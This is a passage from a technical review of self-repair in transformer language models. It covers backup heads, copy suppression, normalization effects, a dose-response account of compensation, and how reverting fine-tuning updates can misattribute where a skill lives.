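| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
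| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

Repair drops abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The three smaller models repair all of the damage, and the three larger ones repair less than half. Among the smaller models, most of the repair at 410M comes from release, while the 1B and 1.4B models have almost no release and repair the damage through backup. Weaker suppression therefore cannot fully explain why the larger models repair less.

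The small backup term in the large models is also misleading, because B is a net sum in which components that now help can cancel out others that now hurt. To check this, Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their intact outputs at the last token while the rest of the model ran normally. In the 12B model, harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, even though the attention heads' net response had been only 0.07. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well raised harm to 1.02, more than the original deficit. As a control, they did the same to heads that had shown little response.

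Large models have backup heads that protect the answer. It took 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive attention response at 12B, compared with one head at 1B. A response spread over so many heads may include more changes that oppose one another, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

They also propose a reason for the weaker suppression. When they measured the lead after each layer, they found that in the four smaller models it rises above its final value and then falls, whereas in the two largest it peaks at the output. Small models might overshoot and need later heads to correct them. The evidence for this is thin. Suppression and overshoot tend to develop together during training, but the overshoot disappears from the averages when the correct name is compared with the mean of all other tokens instead of the repeated name.

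The scaling result comes from one task with templated sentences, and mainly from one model family. Its error bars cover variation between prompts, not between separately trained models, so a quirk of a single training run could account for any one row of the table. A partial replication in OPT, an older family of open models, found a similar trend. The share of the deficit that reached the output after quantization rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion, compared with 55% to 91% across the Pythia models. But when Gupta and colleagues removed half of all eligible heads at random, repair showed no steady trend with size.

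Model size alone does not determine the amount of repair. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model restored about 70% of a lost logit in tests that removed whole layers on factual prompts, while Pythia-6.9B restored 32% in tests that removed selected heads on sentences about names. Experimenters therefore cannot use one model's repair rate to correct ablation results in another.

### How much normalization contributes

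Normalization is the only part of self-repair in which no component computes anything new. The model just rescales the residual stream, whose norm the ablation has reduced. This rescaling also distorts estimates of a component's importance that come from gradients rather than ablation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that the gradient includes the rescaling and so understates the component's importance. The paper avoids this by treating the scale as a constant when computing gradients.

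Published estimates of its size look far apart:

| Source | Intervention | Normalization as a share of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replacing one head's output with one from unrelated text | The head's direct effect, where that effect is largest | About 30% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Setting ten retrieval heads to zero in GPT-2 XL | Total repair | 14% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Removing a deficit of about 0.8 logits in six Pythia models | The direct contribution removed | 1–15% |
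| *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | Swapping the activations of one or two key neurons | The change in a later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |

The shares have different denominators, and only the 30% and the 1–15% are close to comparable. The gap between those two has at least two likely sources. Rushing and Nanda note that, because they capped each token's share, their average could partly reflect how often normalization repaired more than the head contributed. They also tracked the correct token's own logit, whereas Gupta and colleagues tracked the difference between two logits. Scaling all logits up by 2% adds 0.20 to a logit of 10 but only 0.08 to a difference of 4.

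*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) bases its estimate on a different kind of intervention. Its experiments use the task of judging statements true or false. They replace a neuron's activation with the one from a matching statement of the opposite truth value, sometimes exaggerated several times, and measure how the contributions of later neurons change. Removing a vector that points along the stream shortens the stream, but reversing a vector may not. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. The intact stream has length √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2. Deleting the vector reduces this to 10, while reversing it leaves the length at 10.2.

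In an audit of three models, the swaps sometimes increased the norm of the residual stream, which weakens every remaining contribution. In half of the cases examined, this change in scale should have moved the later neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change. The 4.5% comes from the most exaggerated swap, and at ordinary strength the figure never exceeded 0.6%. Rescaling also multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it cannot change the contribution's sign. One neuron's contribution in Qwen2.5-7B went from −2.86 to +4.08 on true statements, so what the model computes must have changed.

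All three results can therefore be right. Normalization matters most when an experimenter deletes a large output and measures a single logit, and least when the replacement has about the same norm as the original and the score is a logit difference. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the normalization scale during the test or avoiding zero ablation, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* keeps the frozen scale as a control for any experiment that deletes a component. Reverting a small fine-tuning update replaces an output with a similar one, so normalization should account for little of the repair, although none of these studies measured it.

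## Whether compensation starts with the damage or is always present

Apart from normalization, self-repair comes from later components whose contributions change after an ablation. There are two accounts of why they change. On the *recruitment* account, a backup component is inactive while the main component works and takes over when it fails. On the *standing opposition* account, later components already counteract the main component's signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. Ablation weakens the signal, so they counteract it less. An experimenter who compares only the intact and ablated models could mistake this reduction for a backup taking over.

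The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for partial damage. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal fell below some level, whereas standing opposition would change slightly after even slight damage and steadily more as the damage increased. Full ablation gives only two data points, the intact signal and the fully ablated one, which fit either account. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which makes the fullest case for standing opposition, therefore varies the signal in steps.

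### The dose axis

In the main experiments, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) classify statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The score is the *verdict margin*, the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the average for the wrong one. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two MLP neurons, called the *core*, with their activations on the partner statement removed 53–57% of the margin.

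Suppose a core neuron has activation *a* on the current statement and *a*′ on its partner, with midpoint μ = (*a* + *a*′)/2. Forcing the neuron to a fixed value *v*, which researchers call clamping, gives it the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v-\mu}{a-\mu}$$

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal, or clean, value. A dose of −1 is its value on the partner statement, which signals the opposite verdict. A dose of 0 is the midpoint, which signals neither verdict.

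Zero, mean and resample ablation all clamp the neuron to some value, so each can be placed on this axis. But the experimenter does not choose the dose, which varies between prompts. The example below uses one neuron and only two pairs of statements, on which its four activations average 1.5. The doses are for the true statement in each pair.

| | Activation on true statement | Activation on false statement | Midpoint | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
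|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 6 | −2 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Pair 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +0.5 |

On pair 2, zero ablation gives the neuron the same value it has on the false statement, while mean ablation leaves half of the true signal. Neither method produces a dose of 0, where the signal is gone. If a later component responds in proportion to the dose's distance from +1, its response under zero ablation will be four times as large as under mean ablation on pair 2, but only a third larger on pair 1.

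Real doses can be more extreme, because *a* − μ is small when a neuron barely distinguishes the two statements, and a small *a* − μ makes the dose large. Mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. In resample ablation with other statements from the same task, the dose depends on which statement is randomly drawn. It stays near +1 if that statement has the same verdict and moves to about −1 if it has the opposite verdict. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes part of the irregularity in earlier self-repair results to these uncontrolled doses.

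### Measuring a component inside the damaged model

To measure how a later component responds, the researchers nest one intervention inside another. They first set the core to a chosen dose on the current statement and to the mirror-image value on its partner, equally far from the midpoint on the other side. With the core still clamped, they replace the later component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement in that same damaged model. The resulting fall in the verdict margin *D* is the component's contribution at that dose:

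$$E(\lambda) = D(\lambda) - D(\lambda,\ \text{component swapped})$$

The component supports the correct verdict if *E* is positive and opposes it if *E* is negative. Because *E* is a total effect, it includes the component's effects through later layers, which direct readouts miss.

One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 promotes words such as "wrong". In the intact model, it contributed −1.42 logits on true statements, so it opposed the correct verdict. With the core at −1, the model still answered correctly by a margin of 1.55. Swapping this neuron reduced the margin to 1.08, so its contribution had risen to +0.47.

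The paper's central claim is that such contributions follow a straight line between doses of −1 and +1:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope γ (unrelated to the mask γ used for grafting) is how strongly the component is coupled to the core. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*. For example, a counterweight with *own* = −0.2 and γ = −0.4 contributes −0.6 in the intact model, −0.2 when the core is neutral and +0.2 when the core signals the opposite verdict. A before-and-after comparison would make it look like an opponent that became a backup, although it follows the same rule throughout.

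### How well the line fits

The researchers chose the later components from the weights alone, before running any interventions. They looked for neurons and attention outputs that raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity, and found 81 in positions where the core could affect them. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Selecting components differently could give a different ratio of counterweights to relays.

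Passing this test requires a reliable slope but not a good straight-line fit. To test the shape, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, allowing *own* to differ between true and false statements, and then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the average response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line. Joining the neighboring measurements predicted the new points with about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a quadratic curve did better still. Past −1 most responses level off, so the law covers only the range between a neuron's normal value and its value on the partner statement.

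The measurements are averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements per model, so they could rise gradually even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt. Ruling this out would require response curves for single prompts.

The weights also predict how strong the coupling is. For each component, the researchers measured how closely the vector that the core writes aligns with the weights the component uses to read the residual stream. Better-aligned components tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Alignment ranks the slopes but doesn't predict their sign or size, and it tracks a component's contribution in the intact model about as well. This suggests that the coupling is a property of the trained network, not a product of the intervention. However, it does little to distinguish the two accounts, because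 a dormant backup that reads the main component's output would also need aligned weights.

The same components also responded in the base versions of all four models, so instruction tuning did not create the coupling. In base Qwen, however, they restored 22–27% of the margin that the intervention had removed, compared with 9–10% in the instruction-tuned version. The drop was similar in Mistral and smaller in Gemma. Instruction tuning had strengthened the verdict more than the compensation. Fine-tuning can therefore change the share of damage that a model repairs, even when the same components do the repairing.

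### The law in GPT-2 small

The researchers repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already identified the heads and their roles. They treated name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each sentence with a copy that had the two names swapped. Ten heads in the circuit sit in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

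Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, for one of the backup name-movers. Head 10.0, the third main name-mover, was also a counterweight, so it partly backs up the other two. Two documented backup heads showed no measurable response.

The remaining head, 11.10, is the other negative name-mover, and its response was curved. Much of the core's influence on it passes through head 10.7. When the researchers clamped 10.7 together with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. This fits the earlier finding that the two negative name-movers compensate for each other.

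The list of seven is less reliable than it looks, because the fits depend heavily on the intact model's measurements. When the researchers left those measurements out, two of the ten heads no longer passed, and a head in layer 8 passed even though the intervention cannot affect it. The result for head 10.7 is much more reliable than those for the backup heads, whose slopes are small.

### Adjacent layers that correct each other

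Components also often oppose each other in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

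In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average similarity of about −0.2. This is large for vectors with 4,096 entries, because the similarity between random ones is rarely more than a few hundredths from zero. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. In OLMo 7B, it was absent early in training, appeared by about a fifth of the way through and then strengthened, so the models learn it during pretraining.

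Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer's output causes the next layer to oppose it by varying how much of that output reached the next layer, from none to double the normal amount. The opposition grew almost linearly with the amount supplied. They plotted individual tokens, so averaging over prompts cannot explain the smoothness. This is probably the best evidence that some compensation is graded and active before any damage, although it concerns the direction of a layer's output, not the model's answer.

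When none of the first layer's output reached the second, the similarity became positive. The second layer now added some of what was missing, most noticeably in the earlier layers. If it had only been cancelling the first layer's output, the similarity would have been about zero, so the end of that cancellation explains only part of the response. Patrawala and colleagues warn that so large a change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the boost may be a separate form of self-repair. The result is still some of the first evidence of compensation in early layers, though it does not show whether the information that later layers need survives.

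The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the second layer's response to small changes in its input and looked at the directions that carried most of the first layer's output. The second layer cancelled some of these directions almost completely and amplified others by about half. Removing a layer therefore removes both output that the next layer would have cancelled and output that it would have amplified.

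GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern between adjacent layers. GPT-2 small has some of the best-documented self-repair, so self-repair cannot require adjacent-layer correction.

### Backups that look inert

The case for recruitment rests on components that seem to do almost nothing until the main ones are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of that component in the intact model. The proof uses a simple network. Let *q* be 1 when the main path is present and 0 when it is gone, and let *b* be the backup's activation, normally 1. Together they contribute

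$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

to the answer. With the main path present, *b* is multiplied by zero, so removing the backup has no effect. With the main path gone, the whole contribution comes from *b*.

This case also fits the dose law exactly, even though it looks like clear recruitment. The proof uses only the two end values of *q*. If *q* can fall gradually, removing the backup loses a fraction 1 − *q* of the contribution, which is none when the main path is at full strength, half at half strength and all at zero. This loss is a straight line with *own* = 1 and γ = −1, and the two terms cancel in the intact model. A component can thus be inert in the intact model and still respond to the slightest damage, so inertness alone is not evidence of a switch.

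The backup heads in GPT-2 small are partly active even in the intact model, and their contribution grows as more of the main name-mover heads are removed. This growth preserves part of the logit difference, which fell by a further 0.57 when the researchers not only removed the main heads but also held the backups at their intact outputs. A gradual increase fits the dose law well, but three main heads provide too few data points to judge its shape with much confidence.

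Taken together, these heads already favor the correct name in the intact model, so they do not really fit the description "standing opposition". Their negative slopes mean only that they contribute less than they would if the main heads were weaker. The term "counterweight" covers both these heads and those that work against the correct name, such as head 10.7. Distinguishing the two requires not just the slope but also the sign of the component's contribution in the intact model, as with McGrath and colleagues' distinction between erasure and self-repair.

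Gupta and colleagues found that cutting only the backup heads' direct input in the Pythia models did not reproduce the backup response. This is evidence against a version of the theory in which each backup simply reads the main head's signal. The result is consistent with the dose law, which allows for indirect influence like that seen in head 11.10. But the weight-based predictor covers only direct connections, so it would probably miss backups like these.

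In the components tested so far, the evidence favors the view that compensation is a graded response already present before the damage. It supports opposition as the cause of compensation in copy-suppression heads and many of the truth-related neurons. For backup heads, the two accounts partly describe the same behavior in different words.

### What would decide between the accounts

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* says its account would be refuted by a component that has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model but becomes active once the core is ablated. Its experiments do not rule out such components. They cover one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and a small test on GPT-2. The truth-related components were also chosen for the words they write, and a component that would refute the account might not write recognizable words at all. Measuring dose on a single axis also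 depends on there being two possible answers. With more answers, different components may respond to different aspects of the signal, so one number would not describe the dose for all of them.

A better test would start with components that ablation has shown to compensate and apply many doses slightly below +1, one prompt at a time. A response that stays flat and then rises sharply would mean that the damage recruits the compensation, while a slope from the start would mean that the coupling was always present.

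The answer affects how accurately tests that revert fine-tuning updates measure an update's contribution. Reverting a small update usually changes a component's output only slightly, which corresponds to a dose close to +1. If compensation is graded, even this slight change will cause a proportional response, and the measured loss will be too small by a similar fraction for large and small updates. If backups switch on only after serious damage, reverting a small update should cause little compensation, and the measured loss will be closer to what the update contributed.

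## How reverting an update can understate or misplace its role

If later components offset a fixed fraction of an update's direct effect, reverting the update lowers performance by less than that direct effect, but the drop still matches the update's share of the fine-tuning gain. Compensation distorts the test more when one update's effect depends on whether another is in place. A revert test may then attribute the gain to the wrong weights, or to none. An experimenter can measure this dependence by comparing the performance lost by reverting an update with the performance recovered by keeping only that update.

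### Revert cost and keep recovery on one scale

Let *v*(S) be the share of the fine-tuning gain that remains when the experimenter keeps only the updates in the set S and resets all other weights to their pretrained values. If the pretrained model scores 20, the fine-tuned model scores 80, and the model with only the updates in S scores 50, then *v*(S) is 0.5. *v* is 0 with no updates and 1 with all of them.

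Now divide the whole fine-tuning update into a part A and the rest, R. Reverting A leaves exactly R in place, so

$$\text{cost}(A) = 1 - v(R), \qquad \text{recovery}(A) = v(A)$$

and the difference between them is

$$\text{cost}(A) - \text{recovery}(A) = 1 - v(A) - v(R)$$

The right-hand side is the interaction between the two parts, meaning the gain they produce together minus the gain each produces alone. If A alone recovers 0.7 of the full gain and R alone recovers 0.8, reverting A loses only 0.2 of it, so the gap is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The gap is negative when the parts can supply some of the same gain, and positive when some of the gain requires both. Swapping A and R leaves the gap unchanged, so it describes the pair rather than either part.

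This interaction has the opposite sign from that of the GPT-2 small heads, where the value of 0.63 measured extra damage. Redundancy makes the joint damage larger than the sum of the separate losses, but the joint gain smaller than the sum of the separate recoveries.

This derivation is unpublished reasoning from the definitions. Liao and colleagues define both measurements for weights, but report the loss from reverting an update in points of accuracy and recovery as a share of the gain. The subtraction works only if both are on the same scale.

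R usually contains many updates, and the gap combines A's interactions with all of them. For ablated heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that removing a set of heads changes another head's effect by exactly the sum of its pairwise and higher-order interactions with that set. The same algebra applies to *v*, so interactions can cancel. If A overlaps with one update (−0.3) and depends on another (+0.3), the gap is zero even though both updates change A's effect. A gap of zero therefore does not prove that A is independent of the other updates.

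### Four toy models

Suppose fine-tuning changes two components, A and a later one, B, and each update can add 2 logits in favor of the right answer. All values in the toy models below are in logits. In every row, reverting B's update causes the same drop as reverting A's, and the two updates have the same recovery.

| Toy model | What happens | Gain | Cost of reverting A | Recovery from keeping A | Gap |
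|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | An inherited component cancels half of what A and B write | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | B writes only when A's signal is missing | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Ceiling | A and B both write, but the output cannot exceed 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Chain | B works only on what A writes | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

In the suppressor model, A and B together write 4 and the inherited suppressor subtracts 2. Reverting A leaves B's 2, and the suppressor then subtracts 1, so the output falls from 2 to 1. A wrote 2 and the loss is 1, so the test understates A's direct write by half. It still correctly measures A's share of the gain, which is one half. Inherited suppressors are realistic, because *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that the components that respond to damage in instruction-tuned models also respond in their base versions.

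The backup and ceiling models work differently but give identical results for every combination of updates. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the difference using terms from the philosophy of causation. If two stones hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have been enough to break it, they *overdetermine* its breaking. If one stone breaks the bottle before the other arrives, the first *preempts* the second. In both cases, the bottle would still break if either stone were removed. The ceiling model is a case of overdetermination, and the backup model is a case of preemption.

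Mueller argues that a single ablation would still reveal the component that acts first and hide only the backup. This holds only if the backup is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that backups usually are incomplete. If they replace about 70% of a component's effect, as in the Hydra study, the remaining 30% is normally large enough to notice. If B in the backup model can write only 1.4, reverting A lowers the output by 0.6 and reverting B doesn't change it.

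This asymmetry does not distinguish backup from a ceiling either. If A always writes 2, B always writes 1.4 and the output cannot exceed 2, reverting A again lowers the output by 0.6 and reverting B does not change it. Distinguishing the two requires another measurement, such as what B writes before and after A is reverted. In the original models, B's contribution rises from 0 to 2 under backup and stays at 2 under a ceiling.

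Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that components with the same effect usually add to each other. The following year, Nief and colleagues reported two routes to a fine-tuned fact, either of which was sometimes enough on its own. This is a possible case of overdetermination, but it fits the backup model just as well.

In the chain model, B converts A's output into a usable form, so neither update helps without the other. Reverting either one removes the full 2-logit gain, so the two losses add up to twice the gain. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found a milder version of this pattern, in which some behaviors take many more fine-tuned layers to install in a base model than to remove from the tuned one.

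*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts connections in a network in much the same way. Parts whose effects add up form an ADDER gate, parts that can each do the job alone form an OR gate, and parts that are all necessary form an AND gate. Tests that break a working run can miss inputs to an OR gate, and tests that restore a broken run can miss inputs to an AND gate, but each finds every input to the other two types. Chen and colleagues worked with activations. For weights, reverting an update corresponds to breaking a working run, and keeping it corresponds to restoring a broken one.

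They also warn that the two tests must use comparable cutoffs. Suppose an experimenter counts an update as important if reverting it loses more than 5% of the gain, but requires that keeping only that update recover 20%. An update that independently supplies 10% of the gain would pass the revert test and fail the keep test, so it would look like part of an AND gate. Taking the difference between the loss and the recovery avoids this error.

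One might instead want a single fair score for each update. *ShapLoRA* (2026), a method for dividing a limited budget of trainable weights among LoRA adapters, draws on the *Shapley value*, which averages a part's contribution over different combinations of the other parts. For an update divided into A and R, it is

$$\phi(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{cost}(A) + \text{recovery}(A)\right]$$

In all four toy models, this average is 1 logit, half of the gain. This divides the credit reasonably, but it does not distinguish an update the model can do without from one it needs.

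### When cost and recovery agree

Cost and recovery are equal whenever the updates are independent and everything after them responds linearly. Say the updates in A add a vector *a* to the residual stream and those in R add *r*, whether or not the other part is in place. Let the score change by *w* · *x* when the stream changes by *x*. The vector *w* covers the whole later network, including any component that amplifies or opposes the signal. Then

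$$v(A) = \frac{w\cdot a}{w\cdot(a+r)}, \qquad 1 - v(R) = 1 - \frac{w\cdot r}{w\cdot(a+r)} = \frac{w\cdot a}{w\cdot(a+r)}$$

and the gap is zero. A linear suppressor changes *w* but cannot open a gap, however strong it is. The gap is therefore a measure of interaction and not of self-repair in general, because self-repair that is exactly proportional to the damage leaves no trace in it.

Independence is hard to satisfy in a transformer, because later layers read what earlier layers write. Suppose two successive layers multiply the stream by matrices M_A and then M_B, each including the part that passes the stream through unchanged. Fine-tuning adds Δ_A and Δ_B to them, and the total change is

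$$(M_B+\Delta_B)(M_A+\Delta_A) - M_B M_A = M_B\Delta_A + \Delta_B M_A + \Delta_B\Delta_A$$

The first term is A's update processed by B's pretrained weights, and the second is B's update applied to the pretrained output of A. The last term is the interaction, since it exists only when both updates are in place, and it appears even though every layer is linear.

For small updates, this term can be tiny. Suppose two pretrained layers each multiply their input by 1.5, and fine-tuning raises each factor by 1%, to 1.515. For an input of 1, the output rises from 2.25 to 2.295. Reverting one update removes 50.2% of that gain, while keeping only that update preserves 49.8%, a difference of about half a percentage point.

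Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often stays in this range. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) reports that LoRA adapters trained on an image task ended close to their starting values across five random seeds and four learning rates. This is typical of *lazy training*, in which the weights move so little that the network responds almost linearly to the change. But its evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the adapter weights, which does not measure how linearly the network responded.

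Small weight changes can also have large interactions. A 1% change may be concentrated in the directions that another update acts on, and a model with dozens of changed layers has many products like the one above. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, individual components responded almost linearly to damage, but the effects of damaging two core neurons were not additive. At low doses, damaging both moved the later components by more than the sum of the two separate responses. When only one neuron was damaged, the other still carried part of the signal.

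The score can create a gap by itself. Suppose the pretrained model gives two possible answers equal probability, and A and B each independently add 4 to the logit difference. Together they raise the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9997, and with A reverted it is 0.982. Reverting A therefore removes only 3.5% of the gain in probability, while keeping only A recovers 96.5%. For the logit difference, both figures are 50%. The two effects on the logit difference add, and the apparent redundancy arises because probability cannot exceed 1. Accuracy has the same limit, so *v* has a definite meaning only for a stated score.

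### How reverting differs from zeroing

Reverting disturbs the network much less than zeroing, because the reverted component still runs on its pretrained weights. When attention updates are as small as those in the chart-reading models, zeroing makes a change roughly a hundred times as large as reverting does.

Removing a single direction can cause the same problem. Liao and colleagues selected directions from a head's update and deleted them from the head's output weights. The deleted part was on average 28.4 times as large as the update's own part in those directions, and nearly all of it came from pretraining.

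Zeroing a component instead of reverting it can inflate its apparent role in fine-tuning. In a version of the toy models, suppose a component's pretrained weights already contributed 3 logits to the right answer and its update adds 2 more. Reverting the component removes 2 logits, which is the whole fine-tuning gain. Zeroing it removes 5, or 250% of the gain.

There is also no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing its output. *Deletion* is the loss of information the component had computed from the input. *Spoofing* occurs when the replacement value misleads later layers, either by resembling the output for a different input or by forming a combination that never occurred in training.

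To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least harm. For the median component on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the resulting loss was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. The best constant cannot do worse than zero, but the difference could have been smaller. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the zero itself rather than from the missing information.

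The error grows when an experimenter zeroes many parts of a model at once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), setting 71–95% of the connections between components to zero reduced accuracy to below 1% in models with 410 million parameters or more. Replacing them with their average values instead kept accuracy between 14% and 68% across the models tested, on the type of input used to find each circuit.

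Zeroing does not always exaggerate a head's importance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for math word problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zeros in place of their outputs and by 36.3 with average outputs, a difference smaller than the spread between test samples. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6. The similar results support the claim that the selected heads matter, but they provide little evidence about fine-tuning, because mean ablation removes a head's pretrained function along with any change from fine-tuning.

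The same limit applies to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which zeroes attention heads in models trained to reason. It treats a large loss as evidence only that the model needs those heads under complete ablation. This is sound because a reasoning model may need a head for something it learned before the reasoning training.

Reverting largely avoids the spoofing problem, because pretrained weights produce outputs that later layers learned to read during pretraining. It doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the reverted component receives a residual stream altered by the remaining updates, and its output goes to later layers that may have been tuned together with it. Neither version of the model ever used this combination. If fine-tuning changed both what one layer writes and how the next layer reads it, reverting only the first could leave the model worse than it was before fine-tuning.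 *v*(R) would then be negative, and the revert cost would exceed 100%.

A small disturbance does not guarantee an accurate test, because components that normally oppose the update's effect would oppose it less, offsetting small losses too. The possible sources of the skill do limit compensation in a revert test. Reverting every update reduces the gain to zero by definition, so any gain that survives reverting component A's update must depend on at least one of the remaining updates. Inherited components may help, for example when a pretrained backup head uses a signal that component B's update introduced, but they cannot produce the gain alone.

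When a pretrained function is ablated, an untouched backup head can take over the whole task. By contrast, if reverting update A reduces performance only slightly, the substitute must involve the other changed weights, which narrows the search for it. This also applies to suppressors inherited from the pretrained model. They can hide a loss by subtracting less, but only from something that another update, or the pretrained model, is still writing.

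The limit applies to the measured gain, not the underlying ability. A pretrained model may be able to solve a problem but almost never do so, because it continues the text differently. Fine-tuning might mainly teach it to start answering. One small remaining update could then switch on a large mechanism inherited from pretraining, and the model would recover most of the skill with hardly any fine-tuned weights. The compensation would still depend on that update, but most of the computation would be inherited. No source used here tests this possibility directly.

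### Crediting the compensator

The simplest mistake is to revert A and conclude that the skill was always in whatever still produces the answer. In the backup model, B writes nothing before A is reverted and writes 2 afterward. B's update does contain a working copy of the skill, but the intact model was using A's copy.

A related mistake occurs in step-by-step searches, where an experimenter reverts one update at a time and leaves it reverted if the score does not fall. In the backup or ceiling model, reverting A first does not lower the score, so A stays reverted. Reverting B then lowers the score by the full 2 logits, and the experimenter attributes the whole effect to B. Starting with B gives the opposite result. Chen and colleagues describe the same weakness in searches over activations, which can keep a single input to each OR gate and so find different circuits in different runs.

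A suppressor can also look like a source of the skill. In the suppressor model, reverting A changes the inherited component's contribution from −2 to −1. Ranking components by how much their contributions rose would put this one first, even though it works against the answer both before and after the reversion. Gupta and colleagues likewise note that suppression release does not mean the damaged heads have recovered.

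Evidence for each link in a causal chain does not establish that the first event changes the outcome. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, in the backup model, B's output depends strongly on whether A is reverted, and the answer depends on B after the revert, but reverting A may not change the answer.

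### Blaming a downstream reader

In the chain model, reverting B destroys the skill, but B might only pass on what A learned rather than store the skill itself. If fine-tuning taught the model a set of new facts, for example, A could hold the facts while B converts them into the right words. Reverting either one lowers performance by 2, so we can't tell from the size of the drop which of them holds the facts.

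Tests on activations are even more likely to favor the last component in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If an experimenter runs the model on random words and inserts the neuron's output from the original prompt, the model produces "Prize" without any contribution from the head in that run, because the inserted value already reflects the information the head copied in the original run.

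Keeping weights avoids this particular error. Suppose fine-tuning had created both the head's and the neuron's behavior. Keeping only the neuron's weights would recover nothing, because the neuron would recompute its output from a stream that never received the information about "Nobel". This result would correctly show that the neuron's update is not enough.

B can also amplify A. Suppose A adds 1 logit directly to the output and B adds another 1 whenever it detects A's signal. Reverting A removes 2 logits, because B's response is lost too, and reverting B removes 1. The two drops sum to 3, although the total gain was 2. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching cannot distinguish this arrangement from one in which A acts only through B. Path patching from A to one receiver at a time can separate the two.

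A layer's position in the network may also bias the result. *Frames2LoRA* (2026), a system that encodes a video as LoRA weights for a vision-language model, removed the adapter from one layer at a time, which reverts the update exactly because the pretrained weights stay in place. Removing large updates from some early layers barely affected the score, while removing updates from several later layers did more harm. *Frames2LoRA* suggests that early updates shape intermediate representations and that later ones affect the answer more directly.

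Self-repair is another possible explanation, which the experiment does not test. Reverting an early update leaves many later layers that can compensate, while reverting a late one leaves few. The same pattern could therefore appear even if early and late updates mattered equally. But the difference may also be real. In *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, approximate Shapley values, which do not depend on a single surrounding network, attributed 69% of the contribution of ordinary LoRA adapters to the top third of the layers. Randomly leaving out adapters during training made the contributions much more even, so the concentration depended partly on how the model was trained.

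### Missing both members of a pair

In the backup and ceiling models, either update alone recovers all of the skill, so a map built from single reverts would show the skill nowhere. An experimenter might conclude that the skill is spread thinly over the whole network, when it is stored in full in each of two small places.

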